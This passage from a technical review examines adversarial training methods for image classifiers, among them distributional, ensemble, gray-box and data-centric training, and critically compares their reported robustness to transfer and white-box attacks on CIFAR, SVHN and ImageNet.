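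Smaller angles lose less alignment with the source direction, but they can add very little. If the perpendicular vector has a positive cosine of 0.018 with the source direction, which is a typical size, the best angle is about 5 degrees and raises the overall cosine only from 0.200 to 0.201. In two or three dimensions, a 45-degree cone around the principal direction covers a good part of the space, so a sample has a fair chance of moving towards any nearby target. In thousands of dimensions, almost any move away from the principal direction is also a move away from the source direction.

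The starting cosine of 0.20 is an assumption and may be too high. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average gradient cosine of 0.185 among the source models in an attack, but only 0.024 between those models and the targets. Starting from 0.024, the average sample would have a cosine of 0.017. Some samples would by chance be closer to the source gradient than the principal direction is, but both would be so nearly perpendicular to that gradient that the difference would hardly matter.

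However, attacks can transfer between models even when their gradients have a low cosine similarity. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of five large ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular. But when one image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all five networks soon misclassified it. The image had to move much further along a random perpendicular direction before they did. The plots cover only that image, but they fit the view that models share some directions that cause misclassification, and that random vectors rarely align with them.

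Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if a classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one to change the label, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about 55. An attacker who can search a random subspace of $m$ dimensions for its most harmful direction needs a factor of only about $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 10 if the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. PDA-AT draws a random perpendicular vector without searching for a harmful one, so the larger factor is relevant for that part of the perturbation.

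### Could the samples smooth the loss?

Sampled perturbations could help by making the loss smoother around each image, as well as by pointing towards the attacks they should prevent. The geometric argument covers only the second effect. The clipped 45-degree sample leaves half the pixel values unchanged, so it lies partway between the image and the principal corner of the cube. Training on such samples might prevent the epsilon overfitting that Teymourian and colleagues described, in which a model classifies an image correctly after the full step but incorrectly at points along the way.

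Smoothness does have a plausible connection to transfer. *TRS* (2021) derives a lower bound on how often an attack transfers between two models. The bound rises with the similarity of their gradients, and the link between the two becomes tighter as the models become smoother. A defender would therefore want smooth models whose gradients differ from the attacker's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that adversarial training changes both properties. As the training budget grew, the curvature of the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, while the similarity between the model's gradients and those of other models kept falling. (The experiments used these models as sources, so they don't test how well such a model resists attack.)

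The paper's explanation for the smoothing relies on worst-case perturbations. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and a perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The worst perturbation of a given length points where the curvature is highest, so training on it penalises the sharpest bend. A random perpendicular vector meets only the average curvature over all the directions it could take. If the loss bends sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the others, that average is low, and the random part of each sample does little smoothing.

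Serbes and Baytaş didn't measure curvature, but their results allow an indirect check. On a smooth loss, PGD gets close to its maximum within a few steps, so 100 steps should do little more damage than 10. The table compares the two with and without the sampled copies:

| Dataset | Principal only, PGD-10 to PGD-100 | Drop | With sampling, PGD-10 to PGD-100 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0% to 71.1% | 2.9 | 74.2% to 66.7% | 7.4 |
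| SVHN | 71.7% to 55.4% | 16.3 | 72.5% to 50.6% | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% to 25.1% | 16.4 | 49.2% to 48.8% | 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, sampling made the extra steps reduce accuracy more, which is the opposite of what smoothing should do. The CIFAR-100 results fit the smoothing explanation very well. Sampling nearly doubled PGD-100 accuracy there and raised CW-100 accuracy from 24.5% to 33.9%, above feature scattering's 30.6%. However, the model without sampling was oddly more accurate under CW-100 than under CW-20 on that dataset, so part of the contrast may come from one bad training run. The transfer tests don't help decide between these explanations, because Serbes and Baytaş ran them only on CIFAR-10.

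## Can training cover a whole distribution of perturbations around each input?

Random vectors add variety to a training perturbation, but most of that variety is harmless. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial distributional training (ADT), which learns where the harmful perturbations lie. For each image, the training attack searches for a probability distribution whose samples tend to fool the model, and the classifier trains on those samples. On CIFAR-10, models trained with ADT were about two percentage points more accurate under white-box attacks than models trained with PGD, but their advantage under transfer attacks is much less clear.

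### From a point to a distribution

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the one perturbation in the cube that causes the highest loss. ADT looks for the distribution $p$ over the cube that causes the highest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Deng and colleagues argue that different attacks reach different parts of the cube, so training on a distribution over a large harmful region should prepare the model for more attacks. The region could include high-loss points that PGD misses because they aren't local peaks.

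As it stands, though, this formula reduces to adversarial training. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no distribution gives a higher average loss than one that puts all its probability on the worst point, and the search would return that single perturbation.

To prevent this collapse, ADT rewards the distribution for its entropy:

$$\max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda H(p)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\log p(\delta)\big]$$

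The entropy $H(p)$ is large when the distribution spreads its probability widely, and it falls without limit as the distribution shrinks to a point. A larger weight $\lambda$ favors more spread over higher loss. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so it affects the classifier only by changing the samples used to train it.

If the attack could choose any distribution at all, the best one would have a simple form, which is a standard result in statistics:

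$$p(\delta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

A point whose loss is higher by $\lambda$ is about 2.7 times as likely. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the point with the highest loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the samples approach uniform random noise, which is almost useless for training.

### A loss with two peaks

Suppose an image has only one number that can change, by at most 0.03, and consider seven possible changes:

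| Change | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The loss has peaks at −0.02 and 0.02. A PGD run climbs to the peak on the side of zero where it starts. The classifier then trains on that peak alone, and the update need not lower the loss at the other.

The formula above gives the best distribution for each entropy weight:

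| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Probability at −0.02 | Probability at 0.02 | Probability elsewhere | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 21% | 19% | 60% | 1.31 |

With a weight of 0.02, the distribution covers only the higher peak and does no better than a point attack. With a weight of 0.2, it covers both peaks and the loss drops very little. With a weight of 2, more than half the samples land on weak perturbations. The right weight depends on the loss. The peaks here differ by 0.2, and with a much smaller weight the distribution misses the lower one.

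Random restarts would also find both peaks in this example. A real image has 3,072 numbers rather than one, and the hard part is representing a distribution over that many numbers.

### Three ways to represent the distribution

The simplest version, which Deng and colleagues call explicit, gives every pixel value its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

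The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the budget. With a budget of 0.03, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a random draw of $r=1$ gives a change of 0.026, and $r=-1$ gives 0.009. The formula is smooth, so the attack can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient ascent on the loss.

It makes seven adjustments per image and averages the gradient over five samples each time. This takes 35 gradient computations per image, compared with seven for PGD training in the same experiments, and makes each epoch nearly five times as long.

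The procedure is closer to PGD than the theory suggests. It uses Adam, a common optimiser, with its memory of earlier gradients switched off, so each update moves every parameter by a fixed amount, here 0.3, in the direction of its gradient's sign. The means therefore follow something like seven-step PGD on an average of five noisy copies, which resembles the voting attack of Huang and colleagues.

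This version also can't cover two distant peaks without covering everything between them, because each pixel value varies independently. Suppose two harmful perturbations have opposite signs at ten pixel values. A distribution that picks each of the ten signs at random produces 1,024 combinations, and only two of them, or 0.2% of samples, match the harmful perturbations. The perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found by restarting PGD were nearly perpendicular, so they would typically differ in sign at hundreds of pixel values. In practice, this limits an explicit distribution to a cloud around one perturbation.

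An amortised version needs less computation. It trains a second neural network to produce the means and standard deviations for any image. This generator learns patterns that many images share, so the attack doesn't have to start from scratch on each one. Its inputs are the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the original image and one at its FGSM example. Training uses one sample per image and runs nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

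The implicit version is just as fast and drops the assumption of independence. The generator receives 64 random numbers along with the image and gradients, and outputs a perturbation directly. In principle, different random numbers could lead to different peaks. But this distribution has no formula for its density, so nobody can compute its entropy exactly. As a substitute, Deng and colleagues use another network to predict the random numbers from the perturbation, and reward the generator when the prediction is accurate. Accurate predictions show that the perturbations are distinguishable, but the perturbations may still point in similar directions, since a faint pattern could be enough to identify the numbers.

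The theory is also weaker for this version. Deng and colleagues prove that training can solve for the distribution first and then update the classifier, as PGD training does with a single perturbation. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible distribution, which no version does exactly, and that the densities are bounded and don't change too abruptly. They show that the explicit distributions can meet the second condition but couldn't prove it for the implicit ones.

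### White-box accuracy

The main experiments used a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an entropy weight of 0.01. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all six white-box attacks.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-100 | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.8% | 37.4% |
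| ADT, explicit | 86.9% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| ADT, amortised explicit | 87.8% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| ADT, implicit | 88.0% | 51.2% | 49.8% |

Feature scattering scores highest under PGD, but its accuracy drops sharply under an attack that pushes the image's internal features towards those of another class. ADT doesn't have that weakness. It beats PGD training by 1.5 to 2.3 points under the combined attacks, and the gains were similar on other datasets. The explicit version gained 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN, where the perturbation budget was half as large.

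The most flexible distribution, which was best able to cover separate peaks, had the lowest combined score of the three, so these tests detected no benefit from that ability. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because a generator is too limited to learn a good region for every image.

The advantage also shrank against a better baseline. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that PGD training improves a lot with early stopping and a well-chosen penalty on large weights. With that recipe and a larger network, WRN-34-10, PGD training reached 54.2% under PGD-100. The explicit version of ADT reached 55.0%, the amortised one 54.6% and the implicit one 54.4%. The explicit version's lead fell from 2.3 points to 0.8, and the implicit version's fell from 1.8 to 0.2. Deng and colleagues report one score per model, so differences of a few tenths may well be noise. When they paired ADT with TRADES instead,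 the explicit version still gained 1.6 points under the combined attacks.

Deng and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year, but their six attacks revealed the weakness of feature scattering about as well as AutoAttack did.

### Did the spread produce the gain?

The most direct evidence comes from varying the entropy weight. Deng and colleagues trained the amortised explicit version with weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Larger weights generally produced distributions with more entropy and models with better white-box robustness, but robustness fell when the weight became too large. The two-peak example shows the same pattern, where some spread helps but too much wastes samples on weak perturbations. The network design and the generator stayed the same, so the entropy term must have contributed to the gain in robustness.

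(The weight's numerical value is hard to carry over to other work. The published formula adds up the entropy over all 3,072 numbers, so at a weight of 0.01, halving the distribution's width everywhere would cost about 21 units of loss. That is more than an attack could plausibly gain on a robust network. Read literally, the formula would produce something close to random noise, so the experiments probably averaged the entropy instead.)

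An earlier method, L2L, also trains a generator, but to produce one perturbation per image instead of a distribution. With the same classifier and generator designs, it had 47.1% accuracy under PGD-100, about four points less than ADT. This comparison is limited because Deng and colleagues couldn't reproduce L2L's published results and had to train it with their own settings. L2L's published accuracy under PGD-20, which Baytaş and Deb list in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, is 54.3%, compared with about 52% for ADT.

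Even if the spread helped, the reason may not be that it covered perturbations PGD misses. Deng and colleagues used their learned distributions to attack the PGD-trained network. Its accuracy was 50.03% under PGD-20, 49.97% under the explicit distribution, and slightly higher under the two generators. If PGD training had left a large harmful region uncovered and the learned distributions had found it, accuracy should have dropped well below 50%. The test isn't decisive, because the search for a distribution also follows gradients and could miss the same regions as PGD.

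Smoothness is again a plausible alternative explanation. On 1,000 test images, the loss of ADT models curved less sharply than that of the PGD-trained model. Training on many perturbations around a peak in the loss lowers the loss throughout that region, which could explain a two-point gain even if the perturbations add no new directions.

### Transfer and query attacks on ADT

Deng and colleagues ran transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 and a multi-step attack with momentum. They conclude that their models were more accurate under these attacks than under white-box ones. The same is true of PGD-trained models, so this result doesn't establish how much of ADT's two-point gain carries over to transfer attacks.

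ADT has little to gain against transfer attacks from an ordinary source model. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point of accuracy in that test, and the explicit version of ADT has the same clean accuracy as the PGD-trained network it is compared with, so it could add at most roughly one point. Attacks from an adversarially trained source are a better test. ADT's higher white-box accuracy raises the lower bound on its transfer accuracy by about two points, but the actual difference in transfer accuracy could be larger or smaller.

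They also tried SPSA, a query-based attack that estimates the target's gradient. With 2,048 samples per estimate, the PGD-trained network kept 54.4% accuracy, and the three ADT versions kept between 55.7% and 56.3%. Most of the white-box gain therefore remains when the attacker can't see the gradient. But SPSA still searches for the target's own weak directions, while a transfer attacker uses those of another model.

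### Sampling high-loss points with ATENT

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, start from the exponential formula instead of learning a distribution to approximate it. Their method, ATENT, trains on the average loss over points $x'$ drawn from

$$p(x')\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(L(\theta,x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big)$$

The first term favours points with a high loss, and the second favours points near the original image. If $\gamma$ is very large, every sample is the original image and ATENT becomes ordinary training.

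To draw the samples, ATENT uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise. It starts from a randomly perturbed image and repeats the step

$$x'_{k+1}=x'_k+\eta\Big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x'_k,y)+\gamma(x-x'_k)\Big)+s\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $s$ scales the noise. The gradient moves the sample towards higher loss, the middle term pulls it back towards the image, and the noise keeps it from settling on one peak. When the budget limited each pixel value, the middle term kept training from converging because it acted on only one pixel value at a time. Jagatap and colleagues replaced that term with clipping at the last step.

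As tested, ATENT is close to PGD training from a random start, because the published settings leave very little of the intended spread. Sampling from the formula requires $s=1$, but the experiments used $s=0.001$. Over many steps, this is equivalent to multiplying the exponent by a million, or using an entropy weight of one millionth. On CIFAR-10, with ten steps of size 0.007, the noise in each step changes a pixel value by about 0.03 of one brightness level out of 255, while the budget is 8 levels. The average over samples is also narrow, because the last step gets 90% of the weight and the one before it gets 9%.

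Its results fit that description. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10 network and a budget of 8/255, ATENT kept 57.2% accuracy under PGD-20. PGD training with early stopping kept 56.8%, TRADES 56.6%, and MART, another variant of adversarial training, 57.4%. Jagatap and colleagues searched over stopping points and reported the best robust accuracy, which could by itself explain ATENT's 0.4-point lead over PGD training. When they used the sampler to attack their own model, it was weaker than PGD. It left 59.7% accuracy at 8/255 and 47.5% at 12/255, where PGD left 39.4%.

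The 2020 paper reports no transfer attacks, so its ATENT results bear only indirectly on transfer robustness. It would take a run with much more noise to find out whether sampling high-loss points covers any perturbations that PGD doesn't.

### Perturbations from random numbers alone

Of these methods, Baytaş and Deb's *Robustness-via-Synthesis* relies least on the individual image's gradient, because its generator receives neither the image nor the gradient. The generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which the method clips to the budget and adds to the image. Baytaş and Deb clip instead of using tanh because tanh pushed most values to the budget's upper or lower limit, which made the perturbations less varied.

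In each training step, the generator first updates its weights to increase the optimal-transport distance between the classifier's internal features for the original batch and for the perturbed one. It then produces new perturbations from the same random numbers. The classifier trains on these with smoothed labels and a loss that includes the same distance, which training reduces. The classifier's gradients reach the generator through this distance, but the generator's output does not depend on the image it will perturb, so the method can learn only perturbations that disturb images in general.

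Baytaş and Deb tested transfer attacks from an ordinary source model and from a PGD-trained one, with a WRN-28-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-20 from the ordinary source | PGD-20 from the PGD-trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 71.1% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| SVHN | 95.5% | 82.4% | 65.7% |

They give no transfer results for any other defence, but their CIFAR-10 result for the ordinary source model is poor compared with earlier work. Their model lost 23 points under this kind of attack, whereas the network of Mądry and colleagues lost about one. Serbes and Baytaş later measured 89.4% for feature scattering in a similar test. The comparison is rough because the source networks differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Varying perturbations without regard to the image seems to leave out many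 of the directions used in attacks from an ordinary source model.

The white-box results have the same warning sign as PDA-AT's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 69.0% under seven-step PGD to 48.6% under 100-step PGD and to 27.5% under CW-100.

An ablation suggests that most of the robustness depended on an explicit penalty for changing the classifier's features, rather than on varied perturbations alone. Without this penalty, an optimal-transport term in the classifier's loss, accuracy under PGD-20 dropped from 57.5% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.5% to 6.7% on SVHN, although the generator still trained in the same way.

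One of Baytaş and Deb's tests is evidence against their expectation that generated perturbations generalise better than PGD's. Under AdvGAN, an attack that trains a generator to fool a particular classifier, their PGD-trained network kept 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the network trained on generated perturbations kept 72.4%.

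## What changes when the training perturbations come from other models?

The training attacks described so far all depend on the model being trained, either by following its gradient or by training a generator against it. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes some of its perturbations from other models with fixed weights. On ImageNet, it lowered the error rate under transfer attacks by about seven percentage points compared with ordinary single-step training. But by 2025, newer transfer attacks could fool the same networks about 90% of the time.

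### The ensemble algorithm

The defender starts with a few ordinary classifiers and fixes their weights. Training then repeats these steps for every batch of images:

1. Pick a source model at random from the fixed models and the current model.
2. Compute a single-step perturbation on that source for half of the images.
3. Replace those images with their perturbed versions and keep the correct labels.
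4. Update the current model's weights on the whole batch.

With $n-1$ fixed models, the average loss on the perturbed images is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\frac1n\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_j(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta_\theta(x)$ is the perturbation from the current model and $\delta_j(x)$ is the one from fixed model $j$. The first term is the ordinary single-step objective, which still allows the degenerate minimum. In the other terms, the perturbation comes from a fixed model, so $\theta$ affects only the loss at the perturbed point.

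In the one-number example of a wrinkled loss, FGSM reached a loss of only 0.20 using the model's own gradient, but 0.80 using another model's. If that other model is fixed, its perturbation stays the same however misleading the trained model's own gradient becomes, so training can reduce the loss of 0.80 only by classifying the perturbed point better.

When training uses two fixed models, a third of the perturbed batches still use the current model's gradient, so some gradient masking can remain. On Inception v3, one gradient step produced 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack before single-step adversarial training and 7% after it. Tramèr and colleagues found that this share rose back to 13% with two fixed models and to 18% with three. A two-step attack also became stronger than a random step followed by one gradient step, whereas it had been weaker on the Inception v3 with masked gradients.

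The fixed models' gradients don't change during training, so the defender can compute them in advance for the whole training set. With two fixed models, only one batch in three then needs an attack gradient during training. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the models in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Their Inception v3 model took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for single-step adversarial training. They attribute the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder examples.

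### A guarantee with a condition

They also proved a bound on the loss under a future transfer attack. In outline, for a model trained only on perturbations from fixed sources,

$$R_{\text{future}}\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{disc}+\text{sampling error}$$

$R_{\text{future}}$ is the expected loss under the new attack, and $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the training perturbations. The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}$, measures how differently the training attacks and the new attack affect networks. Replacing a training attack with the new one can change how often two networks agree with each other. The discrepancy is the largest such change for any pair of networks, computed separately for each training attack and then averaged.

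Suppose there is one training attack, and two networks agree on 90% of images under it but on only 40% under the new attack. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5. If the loss counts errors, the bound allows an error rate of 50% even for a model that made no errors in training. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the new attack resembles the ones used in training. Even then it is probably loose, because the discrepancy is determined by the worst pair of networks that the architecture can represent.

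### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet test used three source models held out from training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. Tramèr and colleagues ran five attack algorithms on each model and on all three together, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column shows the highest error rate from these 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under its own single step | Worst error under transfer |
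|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

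Training on perturbations from two fixed source models cut Inception v3's worst transfer error by 6.8 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points. For Inception-ResNet v2, worst transfer error fell by 7.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.4. Both networks became slightly more vulnerable to their own single-step perturbations, partly because they trained on fewer of them.

Adding the third fixed source raised Inception v3's accuracy under transfer attacks by another 0.6 points and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. Its error under single-step attacks computed on the model itself rose by 13 points, since it now generated only a quarter of its own training perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that more varied perturbations help only marginally, and that the main benefit comes from computing the attacks on weights other than those being trained. This is reasonable,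 but they didn't train an ImageNet network with just one fixed source, an experiment that would have separated the two effects more cleanly.

The defence did not improve white-box robustness beyond single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks, and attacks that begin with a random step, fooled these networks about as often as they fooled the network trained with single-step adversarial training. Harmful perturbations therefore still existed within the budget. They mattered little in the transfer test because, in 2017, multi-step and random-step perturbations seldom fooled other models. FGSM was the strongest transfer attack in the test.

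The defence also did well in the NIPS 2017 competition, where entrants submitted transfer attacks and defences, and each defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and the network's clean accuracy on them was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so later entrants could attack it directly. The eventual winner, which removed noise from images before classifying them, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

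### One source or several on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues did train networks with a single fixed source. They trained each of four network designs with a budget of 0.3, using either one fixed source of the same design or three fixed sources of different designs. They then tested each network against FGSM and two multi-step attacks, computed on newly trained copies of all four designs. Each cell gives the worst error rate over the 12 attacks, followed by the average.

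| Network | FGSM training | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8% / 7.7% | 6.6% / 5.2% | 6.5% / 4.3% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 8.9% / 5.5% | 6.8% / 5.3% | 8.8% / 5.1% |
| C, convolutional | 29.3% / 18.7% | 17.2% / 10.7% | 14.5% / 8.4% |
| D, fully connected | 32.5% / 23.5% | 38.6% / 28.0% | 29.8% / 15.6% |

Clean error rose by at most 0.4 points. For networks A and C, most of the improvement came from the first fixed source, which supports the ImageNet conclusion. Network B gained little, as expected, because its input dropout had already prevented masking.

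Network D is the exception. It is close to linear, so its gradient was less misleading to begin with, and there was less to correct by separating the attack from the weights. Perturbations from a single source of the same design made it more vulnerable, but using three different sources cut its average error almost in half compared with that single source, so the variety of sources did matter here. The result has limited scope, though, because all but one of the designs used in the test had also supplied training perturbations.

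### Earlier states of the same model

Ensemble training needs finished source models before it can begin. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) instead uses earlier states of the same network as the sources. The method saves a copy of the network each time the training loss drops by 0.2, and stops saving once the loss is below 0.5. A network that gives all classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so a run that starts there saves about nine copies on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100.

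Each batch then contains clean images, FGSM examples from the current weights and FGSM examples from one saved copy of the network. A different copy is used every quarter of an epoch. Saving copies when the loss drops, rather than at regular intervals, makes them differ more from one another, because a network changes quickly early in training and slowly later.

The idea came from a weakness that Vivek and colleagues found in FGSM training. They saved a copy of a network after every epoch and attacked the final version with FGSM perturbations from each copy. The final network resisted perturbations from the late copies but did badly against those from the early ones, probably because the early copies had not yet developed misleading gradients. Training can't weaken a saved copy's perturbations, since the copy no longer changes. However, copies saved late in the run may already have poor gradients,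 a problem that ordinary pre-trained models don't have.

For their main comparison, Vivek and colleagues took the lowest accuracy under FGSM perturbations from any state saved during training:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 22.9% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Ensemble (three versions) | 54.0–56.1% | 31.0–34.8% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
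| Gray-box | 79.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

At the usual budget, gray-box training beats the best ensemble result by 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 28 points on CIFAR-100. But the test closely matches gray-box training, which also used FGSM on saved states, while the ensemble networks trained on perturbations from other models. The architectures also differ on CIFAR-10, where the gray-box network is a ResNet-18 and the ensemble networks are ResNet-34s. On CIFAR-100, all the networks are WideResNet-28-10s.

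In the CIFAR-100 row, accuracy rises from 65.4% to 67.4% when the budget doubles. Vivek and colleagues describe higher accuracy at larger budgets as a symptom of label leaking, and their training attack uses the correct label. If labels did leak, the score is weak evidence of robustness to transfer attacks.

They also attacked the gray-box networks using saved states from separate ordinary and FGSM-trained runs, and no source state caused a deep drop in accuracy. This is better evidence about transfer, but the attack was again always FGSM. Multi-step attacks designed for transfer would be a much harder test.

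Saving more copies seemed to help. When Vivek and colleagues saved a copy at every drop of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the model became more vulnerable to early states, and to more of them. They suggest that the wider spacing missed some of the states with the strongest perturbations. This makes the strength of the sources at least as plausible an explanation for the benefit as their variety.

### Perturbing the data once

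If the source models are fixed, the defender can compute all the perturbations before training and skip attacking the model being trained. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, call this data-centric robust learning (DRL). For CIFAR-10, they ran PGD on ordinary source models to make 100,000 perturbed images and added them to the 50,000 clean ones. They then took a network that had already had ordinary training and trained it for another 30 epochs on this fixed collection.

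Each epoch uses 50,000 pairs of clean and perturbed images, chosen by how confidently the network classifies them. Each pair is scored by the average margin of its two images, where the margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. If the network gives the correct class 90% and the best wrong class 5% on the clean image, the margin is 0.85. If it gives them 40% and 50% on the perturbed version, the margin is −0.10, and the average is 0.375. Pairs with the lowest averages are chosen first, so training concentrates on images that the network misclassifies or classifies with little confidence. In repeated runs, this selection gave higher accuracy on both clean and perturbed images than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

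The saving in computation is large. PGD training perturbs 50,000 images in each of 100 epochs, or five million in total, which is 50 times as many as DRL. (The count leaves out the cost of training DRL's source models and its starting network.)

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on transfer attacks at a budget of 8/255, with an ordinary ResNet-34 as the main source. QAA is an attack designed for transfer, and the ensemble attack uses several source models at once. These are the accuracies of a WideResNet-28-10:

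| Training method | Clean | PGD | CW | QAA | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 49.5% | 55.5% | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 84.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| Ensemble | 81.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| DRL | 83.8% | 88.6% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 87.1% |

On the larger network, DRL outperformed every other method tested by at least four points under all four attacks, and ensemble adversarial training did worse than PGD training under all four. On the smaller network, PreActResNet-18, DRL outperformed PGD training by about ten points or more. Ensemble training and PGD training were within 0.7 points of each other on that network, with ensemble training slightly ahead under QAA and the ensemble attack.

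DRL's lead over PGD training comes partly from a weak baseline. The PGD-trained baseline loses only 0.6 to 2 points to these attacks, so its transfer accuracy depends mostly on its clean accuracy. Deng and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 86.9%, 2.2 points higher than the baseline here. If that model lost as little under transfer, DRL's lead would shrink by about half.

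DRL's results are also odd because the network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, by 4.8 points under PGD and 6.3 under CW. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is label leaking, because PGD uses the correct label. Another may be that the training collection has twice as many perturbed images as clean ones. Either way, part of the score comes from training on perturbations from ordinary networks.

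The network's accuracy under PGD fell sharply, to 53.1%, when the attacker's source model had been trained on the same perturbed collection, and to 34.7% when the attacker also knew the training loss. Yang and colleagues regard the second case as extreme and close to a white-box attack. But the standard definition of a transfer attacker allows knowledge of the training procedure, and such an attacker could build a similar, though not identical, collection. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy against a copy of itself trained the same way.

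Attacks that query the target broke DRL almost completely. Under the Square attack, which alters patches of the image and checks how the model's scores change, DRL's accuracy fell from 58.7% after 100 queries to 1.9% after 2,500, compared with 0.2% for an undefended network after 2,500. Adding a defence that distorts the scores returned to the attacker raised DRL's accuracy to 78.6%, but the harmful perturbations still existed, and DRL blocks only one way of finding them.

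A larger version adds images from a generative model, three more attack algorithms, a penalty for inconsistent outputs and ordinary data augmentation. It kept 95.9% accuracy under the ensemble attack, compared with 90.7% for a leading adversarially trained network of the same design. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.7%, so it avoided the usual drop. Without the ordinary augmentation, its accuracy under the ensemble attack was 89.0%, slightly below that of the adversarially trained network. The full version's accuracy fell to 31.5% when the attacker knew both the data and the loss.

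### How the 2017 result aged

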